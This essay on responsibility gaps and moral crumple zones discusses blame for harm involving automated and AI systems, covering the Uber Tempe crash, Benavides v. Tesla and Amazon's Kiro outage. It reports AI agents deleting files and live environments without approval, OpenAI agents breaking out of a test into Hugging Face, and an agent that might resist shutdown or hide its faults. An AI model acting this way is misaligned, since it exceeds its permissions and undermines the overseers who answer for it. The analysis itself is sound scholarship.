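In a footnote, Matthias dismissed the idea that a maker might foresee errors statistically. He wrote that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't rule out a mistake, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible. But people rarely need certainty or a detailed prediction to be responsible for something. Someone who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street doesn't know which passer-by she will hit, but she knows enough to be blamed. The bookkeeping firm was in much the same position when it let an agent delete files without approval. The legal version of this question is discussed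 later, under foreseeability.

Sparrow accepted this reasoning for artillery: an officer who orders the guns to fire is responsible for the shells that land off target. He thought autonomous weapons were different because their orders influence what they do without determining it, so there is a stronger sense in which they could do otherwise. He also admitted that the nature of this "could" must "remain somewhat mysterious". His argument relies heavily on the word, but he leaves it unexplained. For the officer, a weapon that might choose the wrong target and a shell that might drift onto it are both known risks.

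Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. As Danaher (2022) reports in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Tigard argues that either responsibility traces back to some human, or nobody is a fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges believers in the gap to say exactly when it occurs and why anyone should worry about it.

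These objections still leave one kind of case in which nobody is to blame. Knowing about a risk makes a person blameworthy only if it was wrong to take the risk. If the bookkeeping firm had tested the agent, limited its permissions, required approval for deletions and kept a separate backup, and the agent had still destroyed the records in a way no reasonable person would have guarded against, nobody would deserve blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller regard this as nothing new, since bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone who built them took proper care. They would accept such cases if the makers had reduced the risk as far as the technology allows.

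Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what proper care means for a bridge, while for AI this is still in dispute. If the experts settle it by asking what is technically feasible, they will be judging themselves. Courts have faced this problem with doctors, and have become less willing to let medical opinion alone decide what counts as malpractice. The point is fair, but people can settle the standard of care, so it doesn't show that a learning machine puts responsibility out of reach. Matthias himself accepted that accidents with the ordinary Mars rover could be blameless, and AI may well produce many more such accidents.

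### Supervisors, volunteers and companies

Another reply is that people can be responsible for what they supervise. According to Danaher's summary, Sven Nyholm compares an autonomous machine to a human subordinate. A manager can be responsible for work she directs even though she does not control the worker's every movement. Others make a similar comparison with trained animals. The bookkeeping agent fits these comparisons fairly well, because it was pursuing a goal the firm had set, with permissions the firm could withdraw.

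Matthias answered that supervision is often impossible. A system may be too fast for its supervisor, or act on information she lacks. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. If a pathologist were available to check each result, nobody would need the program. Sparrow made a similar point about air combat. A human may need longer to decide than the fight allows, so an army that insists on human approval may lose to one that does not.

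Nobody could have intervened during the deletion at PocketOS, but the company could have required a person to approve it first. A company that runs an agent too fast for anyone to check has chosen to give up that control. That choice may be right for the rural clinic, whose patients might otherwise get no diagnosis, but it is much harder to defend for routine work on a company's files.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour "meaningful human control". Among other things, this requires that, for each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in its design or use understands the system's limits and can fulfil their own duties concerning it. A supervisor who watches a screen without the knowledge or time to intervene would not meet this requirement.

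People might also take on responsibility for something they did not control. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person could accept it in advance as a condition of holding a prestigious office. But promising to take the blame does not make a person guilty. Maximilian Kiener, in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), rejects this proposal and argues for a milder one, that people can make themselves answerable for harm done by an AI system, even after the harm has happened. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, similarly propose that those involved in medical AI share responsibility.

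Replit's chief executive did something like this when he accepted fault for what his company's agent had done. The customer then had someone to question, whether or not any employee had been careless. But this depends on someone volunteering to accept fault, and when Grok made a sexualised image of two children, the only apology came from the chatbot.

The last candidates for responsibility are the machine and the company. According to Danaher, Christian List thinks some AI systems could plausibly bear a form of moral and legal responsibility, as companies and other organised groups do. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is sceptical about present systems. An AI agent has no career or professional standing to lose, and the threat of prison can't deter it. Engineers could try to give it a stake in its own future, but an agent that cared about surviving might resist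 being switched off or hide its faults.

Danaher adds that even punishing companies does not satisfy people very much. After the financial crisis of 2008, the public wanted bankers punished as well as banks fined. Still, a company has money, keeps records and can change how it works, and an AI system has none of these advantages in its own right. So if too many employees at the bookkeeping firm contributed to the harm for any one of them to be blamed, the firm is a more promising candidate for blame than its software. Whether the law should make AI systems legal persons is a separate question, discussed later.

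### When a gap might be welcome

By 2022 Danaher had come to think that some responsibility gaps are good. His argument is about tragic choices, where every option wrongs someone. For example, a doctor may be able to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Whichever she chooses, she may feel guilty for years, and others may condemn her. If a machine makes the choice, nobody has to face that guilt or condemnation, provided people also don't blame whoever handed the choice over.

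Danaher would delegate only tragic choices, only to a system that has proved reliable, and only after open discussion of whether to do so. Ezio Di Nucci objects that people remain fully responsible for decisions they delegate, so hospital managers who let a machine allocate treatment are as responsible for the allocation as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even where the choice itself is fraught. He also argues that nobody should have to take the blame for a tragic choice.

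That second reply seems to make the machine less necessary, because if the doctor does not deserve blame, people could stop blaming her. Danaher's best answer is that they won't, and that she would go on blaming herself, so using a machine may prevent blame that argument can't. This still gives little help to the companies discussed so far. PocketOS faced no tragic choice about whether to keep its database, and Google did not have to accuse one publisher falsely to spare another.

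### Is the argument itself an excuse?

People blamed computers long before computers could learn. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability, including the problem of many hands and the use of the computer as a scapegoat. For example, a bank clerk tells a customer that the computer caused a mistake on their account. This may well be true, and because it partly explains the mistake, the customer stops asking who chose the program or failed to check its results. A learning machine makes a better scapegoat than the bank's computer because it can seem to have made its own decision.

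Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2019) call a more calculated version agency laundering: using a technology to obscure one's own responsibility. In their main example, as Danaher describes it, Facebook's automated system had helped advertisers target antisemitic advertisements. Facebook promised to change its practices but denied responsibility for what had already happened, citing the system's complexity. Rubel and his colleagues answer that Facebook controlled how it used the algorithms, profited from the advertisements and saved the wages of people who might have checked them.

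From the outside, agency laundering can look like a real responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible, because a company will describe its system as complex and unpredictable in both cases. But in agency laundering somebody is responsible, and the machine makes this harder to see. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether the company could have kept more control and what it saved by not doing so. Danaher notes that a manufacturer might also have an incentive to design its robots to attract blame, for instance by making them look more human.

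Even if Matthias's argument is sound, it does not excuse such a company, because it concerns particular acts of the machine and leaves open whether anyone was wrong to build, sell or deploy the machine. Matthias himself noted that the maker of a learning lift might still be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. A defendant who relied on the gap would also have to admit to the person harmed, such as a restaurant owner whose records are gone, that it deployed a system it could neither predict nor control.

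### A gap in blame and a gap in payment

Matthias's argument goes most clearly wrong where he moves from morality to law. He says in a footnote that he will usually treat moral and legal responsibility together, and he concludes that the maker or operator of a learning machine can be neither morally responsible nor liable for what it does. But control and foresight are conditions for blame, and strict and vicarious liability already make people pay for harm they did not control or foresee.

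Lawmakers can adopt these rules without thinking that the person who pays is morally to blame. They may think that whoever profits from an activity should bear its costs, or that the victim should not be left with the loss. In 2016 Danaher thought that strict liability, vicarious liability or a public insurance fund could fill gaps in compensation fairly easily. Matthias also mentioned taxation and insurance as ways society spreads the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, but he does not seem to have noticed how much this weakens his conclusion about liability.

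A deployer that proves itself blameless has shown only that it isn't morally responsible for the harm. It may still avoid paying for that harm, because strict and vicarious liability are currently limited. But legislators and judges set those limits, and they can change them without first resolving whether anyone is morally responsible for what a learning machine does.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that compensation doesn't close every responsibility gap. A rich company can pay damages and carry on as before. Liability also does little about a dangerous practice that has not yet hurt anyone, and a victim may be paid without ever learning what happened. They worry that lawmakers who arrange for compensation will think they have dealt with responsibility in general.

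### From learning lifts to AI agents

Recent writers have revived the argument and applied it to AI agents. It is strongest in criminal law, where a conviction usually requires a guilty mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers agents that hire people through online job platforms. A user gives an agent a lawful goal, the agent decides to commit a crime to achieve it, and a hired worker carries out one step without knowing its purpose. Neither human intended a crime, and the agent cannot have criminal intent. The paper also describes a problem of many hands within a single agent, whose behaviour may depend on the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, text the agent wrote earlier and messages from other agents.

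The paper's proposals include strict liability for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, and for developers where there is public harm or systemic risk. They also include offences based on intent for people who knowingly get around an agent's safeguards. Strict liability seems harsh for the worker. It works well when it makes a blameless company compensate an injured person, but a criminal conviction also condemns the person convicted. Danaher cites as a warning the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for crimes that his troops committed in the Philippines, allegedly without his knowledge. A courier who delivered a package for an agent may have known even less, and had no command over anyone.

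In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. DeBardeleben argues that saying the model "went rogue" puts accountability in the wrong place. No human directed each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed, but OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced forms of attack, had made it less likely to refuse, and had relied on a containment system that failed. Matthias's claim about lost control may be true of each action taken singly, but it is false of the whole episode because people at OpenAI set it up. The same mistake is easy to make with any agent that takes thousands of small steps, because the more closely one looks at a single step, the less involved the humans seem.

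*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and would replace it with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. This seems useful because better records may solve the problem when nobody can find out who was responsible, but if the wrong people had control, records will only document the problem, and someone has to shift control to other people.

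The hardest case may be an agent that nobody owns. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner has died, and then harms someone. Whoever released it with no means of stopping it may have been badly at fault, but the victim cannot sue someone who is dead and left no traceable estate. The paper points to maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. If a court could seize the agent's earnings in the same way, it could compensate the victim without deciding whether the agent deserved to lose them.

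## Blaming the nearest human operator

Most automated systems have a person nearby when they fail, unlike the agent whose owner has died. That person may be at the wheel of a test car, watching gauges in a control room or typing instructions to a coding agent. People tend to blame her first, even if she had little control over what happened.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can protect a technological system in the same way. When the system fails, the operator absorbs the moral and legal blame and the technology keeps its reputation, even if nobody planned it.

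The nearest human operator gets blamed because control moves to the automation while responsibility stays with the person. Software now does most of the flying on a typical airliner, but American regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Designers also tend to leave the human whatever the software can't handle, which means rare emergencies. After hours with little to do, the operator has to work out what is wrong and correct it at once.

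The rules for certifying autopilots make this worse. As Elish explains, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish's first example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut itself down, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The pipes meant to replace that water could not do so because somebody had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this.

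The operators had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator. They inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

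Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the popular account stopped with them. The clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen to keep the reactor running. They had also told workers to cut corners when testing valves, to save time and money.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's airspeed sensors. Without their readings the autopilot could not work, so the flight computer handed control to the pilots and turned off its usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The other pushed his own stick forward, but the sticks were not linked, so neither could feel what the other was doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer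 rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct this, the readings became plausible again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators listed several causes, including the design of the warnings and the pilots' training. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Further down, one typical story mentioned that Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

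The crash is a less convincing example of unfair blame than Three Mile Island. Recovering from a stall is basic flying, and the pilots had enough height to do it. Elish grants that they had the information they needed, but argues that years of supervising automation had left the two junior pilots without the skill to use it. That is a good reason to blame the airline and its regulators as well, but it does not clear the pilots. Elish also relies on a few headlines, which illustrate the pattern without showing how common it is. She acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall.

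### Blaming a worker and blaming the software

The autonomy defence and the moral crumple zone can both protect the organisation, because people stop asking who chose the system, who staffed it and who decided how much it could do unsupervised. They look like opposites because the autonomy defence blames the software, while in a moral crumple zone a worker takes the blame and the software is treated as faultless.

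The excuse that suits a company probably depends on what it sells. An airline that uses a chatbot loses little by admitting that the chatbot is unreliable. A company that sells cars or coding agents would much rather say that the customer misused a sound product.

The two excuses also work differently in court. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence, so a company that tells a civil court its worker was careless has admitted much of what the claimant must prove. Blaming an employee is more useful against a criminal charge or bad publicity. If the human operator is a customer, the company isn't vicariously liable for them, so blaming them can save it a great deal of money.

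Blaming the software doesn't always help its maker either. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians running it could not tell that anything was wrong, because the machine indicated that it had delivered no dose. A *New York Times* headline blamed a "Computer Mistake", and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests that the operators escaped blame partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators most easily become crumple zones in the first days after an accident, when there are pictures of them at the controls but no technical report.

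### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel of the modified Volvo to take over in an emergency. Police released video of Vasquez looking down just before the impact. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

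The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States, took twenty months to complete its full investigation. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its classification of her changed between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each change, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path.

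At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected that a collision was coming. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the driver to step in. The software didn't warn the driver when that second began, and an alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, whose radar could interfere with Uber's equipment. Volvo's simulations suggested that its standard system might have prevented the crash or reduced its force.

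So far this matches Elish's pattern, because the machine handed over control too late for any human to use it. But Vasquez was supposed to be watching the road the whole time. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put it. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid or soften the collision.

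The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The agency doesn't assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

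The NTSB still criticised Uber severely. About five months before the crash, the company had removed the second employee who used to ride in each test car, which let it put more cars on the road. It had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. Cameras filmed the drivers, and although supervisors seldom watched the recordings, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber fired nine and retrained the others, so it knew before the crash that some of its safety drivers looked at their phones. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the organisation, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

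Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber eight months before this report came out. The local county attorney's office had worked with the company, so a neighbouring county's attorney, Sheila Polk, took the case. Her letter, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended that the police get an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The decision about Uber may have been right in law, since a bad safety culture is not necessarily a crime, but outsiders cannot check it because the letter gave no reasons.

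The case then went back to the first office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone while the show only played in the background. One argued that a crash was "not a question of if but when" with only one employee in the car. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", as LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports.

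Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona, Fortune (2019) reported. Only its employee, Vasquez, was convicted of a crime. When Uber resumed testing elsewhere nine months after the crash, it made two changes that Vasquez could not have ordered: it put two people in each car again and installed cameras that alerted a driver who looked away for several seconds.

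### Tesla and the driver who accepted responsibility

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the human operator was a customer, so Tesla had more to gain by blaming him. According to Claims Journal (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo.

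On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It ordered Tesla to pay $43 million to compensate the victims for their losses and $200 million in punitive damages. The law firm WSHB, which writes from the defence side, calls this the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

Tesla's response was nearly the opposite of the autonomy defence. It said the plaintiffs had invented a story "blaming the car" when the driver, McGee, had accepted responsibility from the first day, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*. McGee's admission was honest, and the jury assigned him two-thirds of the blame. But a driver can admit his own fault without knowing anything about the manufacturer's, and he can't forgive the manufacturer on the victims' behalf.

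The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much, starting with its name. In the opinion sending the case to trial, the judge mentioned a 2016 Tesla video that included the line "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* adds that Tesla had staged the footage. A year before the video, Elon Musk had warned that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and could not yet "abdicate responsibility". Tesla had warned its customers, but it had also advertised the human driver as a legal formality, which is a good description of a moral crumple zone.

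The jury's division of fault doesn't explain most of what Tesla owes, because more than four-fifths of the $243 million is punishment for Tesla's own conduct. That part is also the most vulnerable on appeal. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked that court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. WLF's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026), a brief filed the same day, opposed the punitive damages, arguing that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible. The appeal was still pending that summer.

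Civil courts can divide responsibility, so the jury could find the driver mostly at fault and still hold the company liable for its share, even if the court later reduces the award. The criminal case in Tempe could not do this. Prosecutors decided separately whether to charge Uber and Vasquez, and no court ever had to compare their fault.

### "User error" at Amazon

A milder example comes from office work at Amazon. In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services had let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior employee called this and another outage involving AI tools "small but entirely foreseeable".

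Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. The company blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage had affected only a service that customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had complained. Amazon also denied that there had been a second outage at its cloud division. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which made the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

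TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon and its critics both thought the permissions were too broad, and they disagreed mainly about what to call the mistake. Amazon had a commercial reason to prefer "user error", because it sells Kiro to its cloud customers.

"User error" could mean an error by the engineer who ran Kiro, by whoever set up the engineer's role, or by the managers who wrote the rules for AI tools. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that Amazon normally required a second person to approve such changes, but employees told the *Financial Times* that the engineers in these incidents had not needed that approval. Afterwards Amazon made review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems, a sensible change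 that corrects a fault in the organisation's rules rather than in one engineer's conduct.

Amazon used the phrase again in March, after outages on its shopping site. It said that in one of the incidents, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The company still described the cause as unrelated to AI, which is hard to accept when an AI tool supplied the bad advice. But Amazon admitted that its own systems had let the engineer's mistake do more damage than it should have. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them.

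Amazon's engineers are at most a weak example of a moral crumple zone. The company named nobody, there is no public sign that it punished anyone, and the December outage didn't lead to a legal claim. But the case shows how easily a company can clear its AI product of blame by describing a failure in its own procedures as a user's mistake.

### Why adding a human can make things worse

Regulators and companies often respond to the risks of automation by requiring a "human in the loop", a person who supervises the system and can overrule it. This safeguard is unreliable because people are bad at supervising automated systems.

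The NTSB reviewed the research on people who supervise automated systems, including air traffic controllers, pilots and workers in simulated industrial plants. It found consistent evidence that people monitor a system less carefully as they come to trust it, which researchers call automation complacency. They are worst at catching failures in systems that seldom fail. A safety driver stays alert when her car makes a mistake every ten minutes, but her attention drifts after weeks without one, so improving the software can make its human backup less reliable. People also lose skills they no longer use. Elish notes that Google's self-driving car project gave up on cars that would hand control back to a human in difficult moments, because its designers did not think they could solve this problem.

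Office workers who check an AI system's output face a similar problem. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 software developers in which 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before using it. The survey came from a company that sells code-checking software and so had an interest in the result. An analyst quoted in the same article blamed pressure to deliver faster.

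Human approval can still work when requests are rare. Someone who has to approve the deletion of a live database, perhaps once a year, will probably stop and read the request. If an agent asks her for permission fifty times a day and forty-nine of the requests are trivial, she'll soon approve them all without reading them. The NTSB's findings are a reason to save approval for rare, irreversible actions, and to use automatic limits and separate backups for the rest.

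Putting a human in the loop can also shift liability to that person, even if nobody intends it. A rule that requires a supervisor without specifying what she must be able to do lets a company comply by hiring someone to watch a screen. If the system fails, the company can point out that a trained employee was in charge and use her signature on each decision to blame her, even if she had no realistic chance of catching the error. The requirement of meaningful human control, described earlier, is stricter. The United Kingdom has gone further for self-driving cars by giving their users immunity from some prosecutions, as discussed later.

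### When it is fair to blame the operator

A weakness of the moral crumple zone idea is that almost any operator could claim to be one, because complex accidents always have many causes and an operator's control is always limited in some way. Elish doesn't say how limited it has to be before blame becomes unfair. Some operators are careless, and if nobody may blame them, a safety driver has less reason to watch the road.

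A test of whether it is fair to blame an operator for failing to prevent an accident needs at least four parts: whether she could tell what was happening, had time to respond, was allowed to step in and had the means to do so. Elish's comparison of her cases suggests two of these, information and authority. The technicians who ran the Therac-25 had no sign of the overdose, while the operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. The NTSB's reconstruction of the Tempe crash adds time, which it measured in seconds, and means, such as working controls and enough staff.

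| Person | Information | Time | Authority | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez, employed by Uber | Clear view of the road; no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | 2 to 4 seconds, had she been watching | Full; taking over was her job | Working brakes and steering; no second employee |
| McGee, Tesla's customer | Knew he was not watching the road; may have misjudged what Autopilot could do | Little or none once he was looking for his phone | Full | Could brake or steer |
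| Amazon's engineer | May not have known how broad the permissions were | Unknown | Could let Kiro act without a second approval | Kiro asks permission by default; unclear whether it did here |

Vasquez and McGee had little time at the end because they had already looked away, so the test has to cover the moment when each of them gave up control as well as the last second before impact. On that basis both deserve a good deal of blame. Vasquez's case is harder, because Uber had given her the kind of solitary task that makes attention drift. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but it also called one long glance a clear example of deliberate distraction. Both descriptions seem right, since boredom explains why her mind might wander after half an hour, but a show was already streaming before the car reached the road.

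The public facts about the Amazon engineer don't justify blaming them. Amazon said the role had more permissions than expected, and someone who doesn't know that an agent can delete a whole environment has little reason to watch for it.

An operator who meets all four conditions may deserve blame, but that doesn't settle how much blame anyone else deserves. Vasquez's choice to look at a phone didn't make it any more reasonable for Uber to leave her alone in the car after catching 18 of its drivers on their phones. The next question is always who decided how much information, time, authority and help the operator would have. At Uber and Amazon, the organisation that put the system to work decided this. Tesla's customer was in effect his own employer, so in his case the question is what Tesla decided when it designed Autopilot and told him what it could do.

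If the deployer is to be liable by default, the deployer has to be the organisation, and it should not be able to pass its liability on to whichever employee was nearest. In the bookkeeping example, that would be the person who asked the agent to remove duplicate files. The firm may discipline an employee who knowingly bypassed a safeguard, but that shouldn't reduce what the restaurant recovers. If the firm could answer the claim by naming the employee, the restaurant would have to pursue someone who didn't choose the agent's permissions and probably couldn't afford to replace six years of records.

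## How people divide blame between humans and machines

In the United States, a company that blames its AI system, or the employee who was using it, often has to persuade a jury. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on how ordinary people assign blame when a machine is involved, usually by giving them a short story about an accident and asking who was at fault. Some experiments find that people judge a machine more harshly than a human who made the same mistake. Others find that people are lenient toward the machine, or that they blame its user less because a machine was involved. Much of this disagreement arises because the experiments compared different things.

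### Mock jurors who can blame the AI

In the newest experiment, which is also the closest to a courtroom, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026). The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They learned a simplified version of the negligence test, covering carelessness, causation and foreseeability. Each then judged two of four invented cases, each involving a loss of $100,000.

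One case resembles the bookkeeping example. Mr V, who sells electronics online, shares a server with his neighbour Mr U, who owns a restaurant. V manages the server but hasn't labelled the files, and he has ignored two emails recommending backups. U gives an AI system the server password and asks it to fix his slow website. The system finds the server full and deletes old data, most of it V's. V sues U and Z Inc., the company that built the system and offers it to the public.

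In the other cases, a scammer fakes a kidnapping with a cloned voice, a man with a kidney condition follows a friend's advice to fast, and an AI system reproduces passages from an unpublished novel that an editor had uploaded.

In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer (Z Inc.), the user and the AI system. Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once, mostly where it had clearly contributed to the harm. Participants gave the AI some fault in 40% of the verdicts on the novel and 37% of those on the deleted data, but in only 16% of those on the kidnapping and 10% of those on the fasting.

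One participant put 65% of the fault for the deleted data on the AI system, because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". This participant in effect made the autonomy defence, giving Z Inc. no separate blame because the company had not been directly involved in the deletion. Another participant gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". Nearly two-thirds of the participants gave the AI no blame in either case, even though the form invited them to blame it.

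People might blame an AI system because they imagine it has a mind. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues asked participants how much the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. The answers barely predicted how much fault participants gave the AI, with correlations of 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feelings, neither clearly different from zero. Two-thirds of participants rated AI at zero on both questions about feelings. These results count somewhat against the worry that companies could shift blame to their machines by making them seem human. But the questions were about the chatbots participants used themselves, and the researchers didn't vary how human the AI systems in the stories seemed.

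A fairly ordinary set of considerations did predict fault. The Path Model of Blame, which the psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues published in 2014, describes how people judge unintended harm. They ask whether someone caused it, had an obligation to prevent it, and had the capacity to prevent it. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the victim, deployer and user by how many of these conditions each participant thought they met. When one party ranked above another, the participant gave it at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the same shares were assigned at random. But when two parties met exactly the same conditions, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random. People seem fairly consistent about who is more at fault but much less so about how much more, which is a reason not to read too much into any single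 percentage.

### Where the AI's share goes

In the second phase, the researchers told participants that the AI system was not a legal person and could not bear any fault. The participants then divided the fault again among the victim, the deployer and the user. Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when fault moves from the AI to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. The amount of leakage depends on where one thinks the AI's share should have gone, so they measured it in two ways.

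Let V₁, D₁ and U₁ be the percentages that the victim, deployer and user received at first, and let *a* be the AI's percentage. Let V₂, D₂ and U₂ be the percentages after the AI has gone. The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the whole of *a*, and counts any net increase for the other two as leakage:

absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁) = *a* − (D₂ − D₁)

The proportional measure assumes that all three shares should grow at the same rate until they add up to 100. The victim's expected share is then V\* = 100 × V₁ ÷ (100 − *a*), and the user's expected share, U\*, follows in the same way. Only increases beyond those count:

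proportional leakage = (V₂ − V\*) + (U₂ − U\*)

Three participants began by dividing blame for the leaked novel in the same way, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. If the deployer took on all of the AI's share, the new split would be 10% for the victim, 55% for the deployer and 35% for the user. If the AI's share were divided among the three in proportion to their original shares, the split would be about 12%, 47% and 41%. The participants' actual new verdicts were quite different from one another.

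| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0 points | −8 points |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points | 0 points |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points | 17 points |

The minus sign for P167 means that the deployer took on more than its proportional share. If each defendant pays only for its own percentage of the $100,000, the company owes $55,000 under P167's verdict, $47,000 under P099's and $30,000 under P033's. If the editor who uploaded the novel has no money, the author collects only the company's payment. P033 assigned the company less fault than it had at the start, though the only change in the story was that the AI could no longer be assigned any.

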